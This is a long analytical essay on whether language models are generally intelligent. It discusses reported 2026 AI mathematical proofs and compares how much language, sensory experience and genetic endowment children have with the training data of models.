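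This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explain human behavior entirely in terms of neurons, people won't stop being intelligent. Explaining the mechanism can be a way of explaining how the intelligence works. We also know that a model learned by predicting tokens, which explains how its parameters got their values but not what they now compute. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Vannacci is right that people and machines differ in how much we know about their origins, but that is a reason to examine more closely what the machines can do, particularly on problems nobody had solved.

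### The mathematical results of 2026

Chen and colleagues already had some evidence of this kind. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), they cited new theorems and unpublished mathematical problems against the claim that models only recombine what they have read. At the time, this evidence was modest. A participant at Leiter Reports quoted a January 2026 paper about AI solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper warned that the right expert could easily have solved any of these problems. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one, apparently without its authors noticing.

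The results soon became much harder to dismiss. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that the number of pairs of points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can lead to infinite speed in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. OpenAI released another 706 significant results in October.

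Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function $\zeta(s)$ with $0 < \operatorname{Re}(s) < 1$ lie on the line $\operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. These zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced.

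In an earlier attempt at the same problem, in August, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but found a new result about the zeta function and wrote it up as a paper. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. According to Anthropic, Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked them and worked out how the result related to earlier research. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the result as AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but added that the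 hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

The successful proof took about six weeks, starting from an idea in early October. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. One proof of the counterpart uses functions with zeros that repeat many times, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude had found two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and Alpöge steered the work towards a similar setting for the real one. Claude then increasingly took the lead. It suggested imitating repeated zeros by repeating a construction called a theta lift, about $\sqrt{X}$ times for a sum over primes up to $X$. Alpöge had little expertise in the area of mathematics this required.

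He released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, passed his checks, one of which used a second, independently written program. Rubinstein also explains why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

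No library contained this proof, so Claude can't have retrieved it. The result is strong evidence against the view that models only store and reuse special cases, at least if "reuse" means anything close to copying. Alpöge chose the direction at an important point, so Claude wasn't working alone. But Claude used ideas that the two of them had found only weeks before, which could not have been in its original training data.

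### Proofs are easy to check

The objectors' best answer is that mathematics suits the strengths of current models unusually well. A program can check a formal proof, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a vast scale. The model can also try one approach after another on a new problem and discard those that fail. On this view, a great proof shows how far training and search can go when results are easy to check, but is little evidence of how quickly the model learns.

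Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won by searching far more moves than a person could, and few people would say that it had general intelligence. Zador describes a proof as a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and says that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the Riemann proof. Others had made the chess comparison before. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on Navier–Stokes, as saying "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

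Search can't be the whole explanation, though. If a proof has a hundred steps and ten moves look plausible at each, there are $10^{100}$ possible routes, far too many to try. A proof checker can only test the steps it is given, so the model needs good judgment about which ideas are promising. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its programmers and chess advisers supplied much of its method for evaluating positions. Claude is a general-purpose model that acquired its mathematical judgment in training, and that judgment was good enough to guide work on a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

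It also seems to work across quite different parts of mathematics. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in more fields than any of the others, with an effective spread over 12, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But they fit both what mathematicians have said about AI proofs and the objectors' picture of a system that has read the literature of every field, which no person could do.

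A participant at Leiter Reports illustrates this last point with an analogy. Comparing models with people, who have far less memory and computing power, is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path to a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy is unfair if it means that success counts only when it takes few resources, because a proof is no less correct for having required a lot of computing power. Unlike a projectile, though, a bird can change course when the wind shifts. If the complaint is that models can't adapt in a similar way, it is again about how they learn something unfamiliar, and a finished proof is only indirect evidence about that.

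The objectors are on firmer ground about reliability. Suppose that a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

When a checker can verify answers to a mathematics problem, developers can let a model make several attempts, throw away the failures and publish the success. Someone who asks the same model to settle a dispute between two colleagues gets one attempt and has no checker. A system can therefore be very good at mathematics and still be a poor choice for work in which nobody notices a mistake until it has done damage. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

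This limits what we can infer from the proofs, but much valuable work is easy to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. If he is right, developers will be able to add some of the most important skills through heavy training, and people could reasonably worry about a system with those skills without first deciding whether it learns efficiently enough to count as generally intelligent.

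## How many words children and language models learn from

Chen and colleagues agree with their critics that language models learn from far more text than people do, but published figures for the gap range from about ten-thousandfold to a millionfold. Several ordinary factors might together explain a ten-thousandfold gap, but a millionfold gap would be much harder to explain this way.

### What a person hears and reads

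Researchers usually estimate how much language children hear by recording a few days and multiplying the result. *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* reports on 12-hour home recordings of 88 babies, made with LENA, a small recorder whose software estimates how many words adults speak nearby. The babies heard 15,152 words on average, but one heard 2,720 and another 37,599.

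A child who heard the average amount every day would hear about 28 million words by the age of five. If every day matched the quietest recording, the total would be 5 million, and if every day matched the most talkative, it would be 69 million, though one day is weak evidence about five years. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lists three similar estimates for children up to age five: 15 to 55 million words from Hart and Risley (1992), 10 to 35 million from Gilkerson and others (2017), and 6 to 60 million from Frank.

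Frank gets this range by assuming that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, which adds up to about 30 million to 200 million words by age 20. Reading two or three 100,000-word books a week would add more than ten million words a year, so Frank's rough upper limit for a literate 20-year-old is 400 million.

Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* starts from 2,000 words an hour, heard and read. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to

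$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words},$$

which Patel rounds to 200 million. This is probably generous for the early years, since babies sleep more than eight hours a day and the Swedish babies heard only about 1,260 words an hour. A lower figure would make the gap larger, so Patel's choice doesn't exaggerate his case.

Another common benchmark is 100 million words by age 13. At the Swedish rate, a 13-year-old would have heard about 72 million words, and reading could plausibly supply the rest.

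### What a model reads

Frank's 2023 comparison used models trained on much less text than recent ones. He put GPT-3's training data at 500 billion tokens and mentioned a leak suggesting that one company had used 3.6 trillion. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported training its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Many leading companies keep their figures secret, but Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

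The table below divides these amounts by the estimates for people, counting each token as one word. Converting tokens to words would lower every ratio by roughly a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

| Person | GPT-3 (0.5 trillion) | Kimi K2 (15.5 trillion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) | A model with 100 trillion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech (6 million words) | 83,000 | 2.6 million | 6 million | 17 million |
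| Five-year-old who hears a lot (60 million) | 8,300 | 260,000 | 600,000 | 1.7 million |
| 13-year-old (100 million) | 5,000 | 155,000 | 360,000 | 1 million |
| Adult, on Patel's estimate (200 million) | 2,500 | 78,000 | 180,000 | 500,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot (400 million) | 1,250 | 39,000 | 90,000 | 250,000 |

Published estimates differ mainly in which people and which models they compare. Frank's range of 10,000 to 100,000 compares children with the models of 2020 to 2023. He puts the gap for the most literate adults at a factor of a thousand or more. Patel's "close to a million fold" compares an adult with a model near the top of his range, since a million times the adult's 200 million is 200 trillion tokens. With 10 trillion tokens, the ratio would be 50,000. For a current model and an adult, 100,000 is a reasonable round number.

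The table also shows a problem with using the gap to measure how well models learn. The gap grew 72-fold between GPT-3 and Qwen3, but Qwen3 isn't a worse learner. Alibaba had more text and computing power, and kept training because the model kept improving. The gap compares how much data each learner received, not how much it needs, which determines its sample efficiency. A company that wants the best possible model has no reason to stop training when the model reaches the level of a child or even an educated adult.

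### Models also learn more than any person does

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and dialects. A frontier model can also discuss contract law, drug interactions and medieval history. It would be unfair to count all of a model's training text as necessary for the skills it shares with a ten-year-old.

Breadth could account for a large part of the gap. Suppose, very generously, that Qwen3 had learned as much as a thousand well-read adults, no two of whom had ever heard or read the same sentence. (The thousand adults are only an illustration, and nobody knows the right number.) At 400 million words each, they would have taken in 400 billion words, and Qwen3 would still have received 90 times as much. This calculation overstates the contribution of breadth, because real specialists share so much of their experience.

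A better approach is to restrict the topics in a model's training data. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to what American schools teach up to fifth grade, when children are about ten or eleven, removing concepts, facts and vocabulary from later grades. They then trained models of three sizes from scratch on the remaining 88 billion tokens, and a second set on the same amount of unfiltered text for comparison.

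Their corpus is less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2's, but still about 900 times the 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered. So even a corpus that leaves out law, medicine and nearly everything else adults know can contain far more text than any child receives. A much smaller corpus might have worked nearly as well, so its size doesn't show how much text a model needs to learn the elementary school curriculum.

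Li and colleagues also tried to get the models past fifth grade by making them larger, applying reinforcement learning and putting examples in the input. All three methods improved performance on elementary school material. Larger models also did slightly better on problems that continued the same line of learning, but none of the methods helped much with material that needed more advanced knowledge. This counts against the idea that a model will learn new subjects easily once it has a good foundation. However, the largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, while Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion. A model a thousand times larger may be able to learn from examples where these models failed to.

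### Training on a child's amount of text

A ratio of total data can't show how much of that data the model needed, so some researchers fix the amount of data and compare the results. Frank told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce impressive sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his comparison with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator".

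GPT-2 dates from 2019 and wasn't designed to make good use of only 30 million words. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models that learn well from small amounts of text. As The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains, its benchmark is the amount of language a person might encounter in their first 13 years. Competitors train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. They can choose any design and process the text however they like. The organizers then test every entry, using some tests the competitors haven't seen.

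Many of these tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. This method suits small models because they don't have to understand an instruction or write an answer. Other tests measure whether a model can tell a plausible event from an implausible one. In others, researchers fine-tune the model on a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

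In the first competition, in 2023, the best entries used a design called LTG-BERT. It learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than by predicting the next word. The winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024, the most successful design was GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one.

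Many competitors in 2023 tried something more like how children learn, a curriculum that moves from simple text to harder text, but it mostly didn't help. In 2024, competitors could also train on text and images together, but none beat the organizers' own models in that track.

The 2025 competition limited computing power as well as data, which stopped entrants from training on the same small collection without limit. New designs and training objectives again produced the best results, and more computing power did not always raise scores. The organizers also added a track in which a small model gets feedback from a larger one. Some entries in this track and in the 10-million-word track beat the organizers' models. But the larger model may have learned from far more words than a child hears, and its feedback can pass on some of what it learned. Success with such feedback therefore doesn't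 show that a model can learn as much as a child does from the same amount of language.

BabyLM shows that developers who focus on small datasets can train models that do much better than GPT-2 did on 30 million words. On grammar, these models can come surprisingly close to models trained on vastly more text. This counts against using the full data gap to estimate how much text a language model needs to learn grammar.

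But the objection to calling models generally intelligent is about more than grammar. Frank estimates that a child who hears very little speech has heard 6 million words by the age of five, and he points out that such a child can still go to school and learn the rules of a new board game. In 2023, he wrote that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations and had no in-context learning. The BabyLM results don't refute the most important part of his comparison, because choosing the right sentence from a pair doesn't show that a model could learn a game from an explanation.

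Frank also warns that researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. A fairer test might shrink the apparent difference between them. He doubts the difference would disappear, because adults pass most of the tests people give to language models despite having received far less text.

### What individual children hear

The BabyLM collections mix speech to children with other text, such as subtitles and books. Models might do better if trained on what children hear, since parents often use short sentences and talk about things in front of them. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) tested this with transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos recorded from the viewpoint of children between six months and three years old.

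They trained a separate model on the conversations of each of 20 English-speaking families, and other models on mixtures of families and on all 20 together. They repeated every experiment with two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT, starting each from five random settings to see how much luck mattered.

On a grammar test that used only words from the transcripts, models trained on one family's transcripts averaged 55% to 58%, depending on their design. Training on all the families raised the scores to 63% to 67%, which is clearly better than guessing, and scores were still rising with more data.

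The models had begun to learn how English sentences fit together, but they scored much worse on tests of concepts and world knowledge. One test measures whether a model can apply what it knows about a category to a new member. For example, if a "wug" is a kind of bird, it probably has feathers. In another, the model has to pick the more plausible of two events. Even with all the families' data, the models scored about 50% on both, which is about what guessing would give.

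These low scores come from models trained on a small sample of a child's experience, so they don't show what a model would learn from all of it. The average family's transcripts had 142,094 tokens, about nine days of speech at the Swedish rate. The largest set had about 48 days' worth, and all 20 together had 2.8 million tokens, or roughly six months. A child who had heard only six months of speech wouldn't do well on a grammar test either.

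To make up for the shortage of recordings, Feng and colleagues used up to 200 million words of invented conversation between children and adults, written by GPT-4. Models trained on this text improved more on the tests of meaning and world knowledge than models trained on the family transcripts. But GPT-4's training included a great deal of information about the world, and its conversations may state plainly what a parent would leave unsaid. A parent who says "Put that down, it's hot" doesn't need to mention the pan, because the child can see it, whereas a model trained on the transcript gets only the words.

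Models also learned more from some families' speech than from others', and the amount of speech didn't fully explain the difference. The variety and frequency of words mattered, as did features of the conversation. Developmental psychologists associate broadly the same features with good input for children. Feng and colleagues also found that the probabilities the models gave to individual words were related to when children learned those words. This suggests some overlap in what makes a word easy to learn, though a common word could be easy for a child and a model for quite different reasons.

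### Grammar that children learn from rare examples

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children learn rules of grammar for which they hear too little evidence. Many rules would fit the sentences they hear, yet children reliably settle on the same one. According to this "poverty of the stimulus" argument, they must be born with some knowledge or bias specific to language that rules out the others.

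English speakers turn the statement "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question by moving "will" to the front: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A child could instead learn to move the first helping verb, which works for simple sentences such as "The man will leave." But in the longer sentence, that rule gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Children rarely hear questions that would show them which rule is right. By one estimate, these make up fewer than one in a thousand sentences spoken to children. Even so, children generally form such questions correctly by about age four and a half.

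Designers don't build knowledge of grammar into a language model, so it can be used to test the argument. If a model learns the right rule from no more language than a child hears, then a learner doesn't need inborn grammar to learn that rule. But most successful models learned from billions of words, so Chomsky could still be right about children, and the models may have made up for their lack of inborn grammar with more data.

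Yang and colleagues therefore trained models on collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The first three cover the range of estimates for a five-year-old, and about three quarters of the text in them is transcribed speech. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of neural network and simple programs that count short sequences of words. They also varied whether the text included direct examples of the rules they wanted to test.

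One of those rules, binding, determines what a word such as "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" means the girl. "The boy said the girl likes himself" is ungrammatical, even though the sentence mentions a boy, because "himself" has to refer to someone closer. A model that only looked for an earlier male noun would accept the second sentence. Only about one sentence in 1,500 in the training text directly showed how to choose between several possible nouns, but children reach nearly adult accuracy at around age six.

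Yang and colleagues also tested questions, the contraction "wanna", and limits on which part of a sentence a question can ask about. English speakers accept "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" to mean "Who do you want to laugh?" Nobody explains this to children, yet one study found that before they turn four, they judge such sentences much as adults do.

The neural models did better than chance after only 10 million words. That is good evidence against the strongest version of Chomsky's argument, which holds that nothing without inborn grammar could learn such rules from so few words. But as the amount of text grew, the models improved less efficiently than children do. Neither the amount of text nor the number of direct examples was enough to explain the difference.

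The comparison with children is imprecise because psychologists test children with questions, pictures and stories, whereas the models had to give one sentence a higher probability than another. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly, and rely instead on how performance changes with more language. On a stricter test by other researchers, models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn two of the limits on questions that Yang and colleagues examined.

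Some of the training text came from TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by a language model. These stories make up a tenth of the smallest training collection and over a fifth of the largest. The model that wrote them was trained on much of the internet, and children don't get help from such a source. If the stories made the rules easier to learn, they somewhat inflated the models' results, and the real difference from children is larger.

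Yang and colleagues then built three kinds of bias into the models, two specific to language and one more general. The biases made the models better at grammar overall, but each helped with only some of the rules in the main test. Children may still rely on some other inborn bias, or on something that no collection of text contains.

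## Whether evolution, the senses and earlier learning explain the gap

Word counts leave out most of what shapes a child. Before children understand their first sentence, they have spent months looking at and handling things, with a brain that evolution has already adapted to the world. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap disappears once we allow for this, along with differences in size and training methods. People come to a new task with years of experience, while the network they are compared with often starts from random numbers.

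### What people bring to a new video game

The essay's best evidence about earlier learning is a video game experiment. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which a figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and reach a door. They gave players no instructions. They also made versions that hid or changed something familiar but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

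| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures that hid where the figure could stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background textures, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
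| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 | 40 |

People finished the original game quickly because they could guess most of it. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all visual cues about objects hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay, which suggests that the 20-minute figure understates the difficulty.

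Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning program on simpler versions of the games to check whether the altered ones were just harder to see. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or how the figure could use them made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network is built on the assumption that they do. The human players slowed down mainly because they could no longer use what they knew.

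The experiment also gives a rough idea of what those cues leave unexplained. In a smaller game, forty people needed about 3,000 actions, and another forty needed 6,500 after the researchers disguised it. The program needed about 4 million for either version:

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{3{,}000} \approx 1{,}300 \qquad\qquad \frac{4{,}000{,}000}{6{,}500} \approx 600.$$

The disguise only halved the ratio. If the disguise had slowed people elevenfold, as hiding all the cues did in the larger game, the ratio would still have been about 120.

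Some of that remainder must come from prior knowledge too, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues made one more version, which also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. But nobody can remove everything a person knows, so we can't use this kind of experiment to measure how much of the remaining difference comes from a better way of learning.

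In the discussion under the essay, one participant cited a program that learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people after researchers wrote basic ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into it. This suggests that known learning methods can be fast when they start with the right assumptions. Another participant objected that the program wasn't a deep neural network. The objection is fair, because writing such assumptions into a program by hand doesn't show how to get a network to acquire them.

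Patel thinks earlier experience explains only part of the gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he adds sixteen years of physical experience to a teenager's driving practice and concludes that self-driving companies have still needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, only 70 times the teenager's total, but Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles. The companies may not have needed all the data they had. The essay attributes much of the difference to the small computers that fit in a car.

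### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years, thinks most of what we know comes from observing the physical world, and not from language. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}.$$

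He compared this with $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. On these figures, the child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the model.

The estimate assumes two million nerve fibres, a million from each eye, each carrying 10 bytes (80 bits) a second. That rate is too high. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed videos of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas, repeating each video 60 to 100 times, and recorded the electrical signals of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. A cell's signal carries information when it changes with the scene, but differences between repeats of the same moment are noise. After subtracting the noise, they found that each cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on its type. A human retina has about a million of these cells, so at similar rates it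 would send roughly 10 million bits a second.

The essay therefore replaces 80 bits with 10. It also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

For text, the essay uses a figure of 40 trillion tokens, about the most that any developer of a downloadable model has reported. It counts only 4 bits of information per token because much of any text is predictable from what came before. The total is $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, and the child's visual input is 15 times as large.

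This figure probably overstates the child's data relative to the text, because the calculation removes more of the repetition from the text than from the visual signal. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent, although they knew that the cells' signals partly overlap. The visual signal may also repeat over time, as when a child looks at the same bedroom wall for an hour. If we count text at 16 bits per token, as computers typically store it, the ratio drops to about 4.

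Other estimates are lower still. According to the review *The restless brain*, about a million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. Over 12 years, the higher rate would give slightly more than the text corpus, and the lower rate about an eightieth of it. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists single-cell measurements from about 2 bits a second, for rabbit cells responding to flashes, to 21, for one group of guinea pig cells. LeCun has also lowered his figure. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his 2026 estimate of $10^{14}$ bytes by the age of four, about the same as all the text on the internet. His estimate works out at 7 bits a second per fibre.

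Even the lowest of these totals is thousands of times larger than the amount of language a child receives. On the essay's assumptions, 100 million words contain about 500 million bits. Counting visual input can therefore close or even reverse a hundred-thousandfold gap in words.

But a bit of visual information can't be treated as equivalent to a bit of text. Data counts as experience of a task only if it is relevant to the task, as in Chollet's measure. Years of looking around will teach a child a lot about objects but almost nothing about the past tense. Patel's allowance for the senses is much smaller, equivalent to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Even with that allowance, frontier models would still have about a thousand times as much data as a person.

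The senses could help a lot with word learning even if each bit of sensory data is less useful than a bit of text. The essay gives the example of a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal shaped like a horse. The child already divides the world into objects and animals, so they only have to attach the new word to something familiar. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

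### People who cannot see or hear

Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point in the discussion under the essay, and suggests adding blind and deafblind people to any table that compares children's sensory data with a model's. He thinks, without having checked, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If a person can lose 99% of the data and still learn to talk, reason and hold a job, then the quantity of data can't explain why people learn efficiently.

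Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites studies, but no one seriously doubts that blind people can become lawyers or mathematicians. The percentage is less certain. The essay's guess is that hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position and movement might together add as much information as sight, so a blind child would lose only half the total.

Even if Byrnes's percentage is right, his point is a stronger objection to LeCun's arithmetic than to the importance of the senses. A blind child receives much less sensory data but can still hold a cup while someone says "cup", drop it and hear it break. The child hears words while experiencing the things they describe, which a text-only model cannot do. The example therefore shows that people don't need enormous amounts of visual data, but they may still need some direct experience of the world.

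Research on deaf people also shows that sensory experience can't replace language. Deaf children whose families don't sign may see as much as other children but get very little language they can use. *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, 2002) compared deaf adults who had begun learning American Sign Language at similar ages, well after infancy. Those who had learned English before losing their hearing did well on tests of signed sentences, while those with little early experience of any language did much worse. Early exposure to English had prepared the first group to learn a new language better than years of seeing the world had prepared the second.

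This complicates Patel's further claim that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He doesn't give a count, and a deaf child of signing parents can follow conversation all day. If anything, the evidence on late signers suggests that a fairly small amount of language at the right age has an effect that a much larger amount of visual data cannot have.

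Byrnes also points out that many frontier models learn from images, which a fair comparison should include. According to a description quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, V-JEPA 2, a model inspired by LeCun's approach, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, whereas a 12-year-old has been awake for about 56,000 hours. Yet LeCun still says that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. Internet video isn't equivalent to a child's experience, because it jumps between unrelated scenes and doesn't respond to the viewer, but the example shows that more visual data is not enough by itself.

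### Models that learn from infants' cameras

Researchers can test the value of a child's experience more directly by training a model on it. A team led by Wai Keen Vong at New York University used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a boy named Sam wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* explains that the model learned to match still frames from the video with transcripts of what people were saying.

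The researchers then showed the model four images and gave it a word such as "ball". It picked the right image 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also recognized many of the objects in new pictures. This is an impressive result for 61 hours of recordings in which the speech often had nothing to do with what was in front of the camera. Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped produce the recordings but not the study, had thought that learning what words mean required special machinery in the mind, but she said the result had changed her view.

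The model learned only tens of words, though, and the tests covered only names for physical objects. It did well on "sand" and "car" but scored at or below chance on "hand" and "room". Children don't learn words in that order. The study shows that a simple learner can get some noun meanings from a child's surroundings, which is much less than learning a language. It doesn't show how children do it.

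The results are stronger for sight alone. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model trained on 868 hours of video from BabyView, the collection whose transcripts Feng and colleagues used. The 868 hours equal about three months of an infant's waking life. The model learned without labels or task-specific training, and the researchers had it perform new visual tasks by comparing its predictions under different conditions. It was competitive on difficult real-world tests with leading models that had learned from labelled examples.

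This is good evidence that a neural network doesn't always need far more visual experience than a child, and it counts against the broad claim that current learning methods are hopelessly inefficient at everything. But seeing well is only a small part of general intelligence, and many animals see well but can't learn a board game from an explanation. No model trained on a few months of infant video can yet talk and reason like a five-year-old.

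### What a small genome can contribute

If a lifetime of experience isn't enough to explain the difference, evolution might explain the rest. Perhaps hundreds of millions of years of evolution gave people what a model has to get from pretraining. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that people are "intelligent from the start", whereas AI can begin "very dumb". Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that babies as young as two months have a primitive notion of objects.

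Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is smaller than that. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \times 2}{8} = 7.5 \times 10^8 \text{ bytes} = 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for the frontier, takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That is nearly 7,000 times the size of the whole human genome, most of which has nothing specifically to do with the brain. The brain has about 150 trillion connections between its nerve cells, so the genome has only one bit for every 25,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have encoded the strength of each connection in our genes.

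The genome didn't have to list every connection in the brain, because a short instruction can have a large effect. "Connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" could specify billions of connections. Similarly, the code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the trained model. The genome could likewise contain rules for building a brain and for changing its connections with experience. Patel himself thinks that evolution found something like the settings of the training process and its loss functions, which determine what the brain learns to predict or achieve.

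Brain layout is one plausible part of this inheritance. If the genome directs signals from the eyes and ears to different regions, and gives each region a suitable structure, the brain has less to learn. The convolutional network in Dubey and colleagues' experiment has a modest version of this built-in structure. Its designers built in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere on the screen, though they gave it no information about what a ladder looks like.

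Drives are another. A newborn doesn't need to learn that hunger is unpleasant. Curiosity may be even more useful, and it can follow from a rule simple enough to fit easily in a genome. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes it as trying actions whose results one can't confidently predict. His example is an eight-month-old in a highchair who keeps throwing toys on the floor to watch them fall. The essay mentions Agent57, a game-playing program that got rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection, including some in which earlier programs had hardly ever found a reward. But Agent57 reached those scores after a great deal of play, so they don't show that curiosity makes a program learn as quickly as a person.

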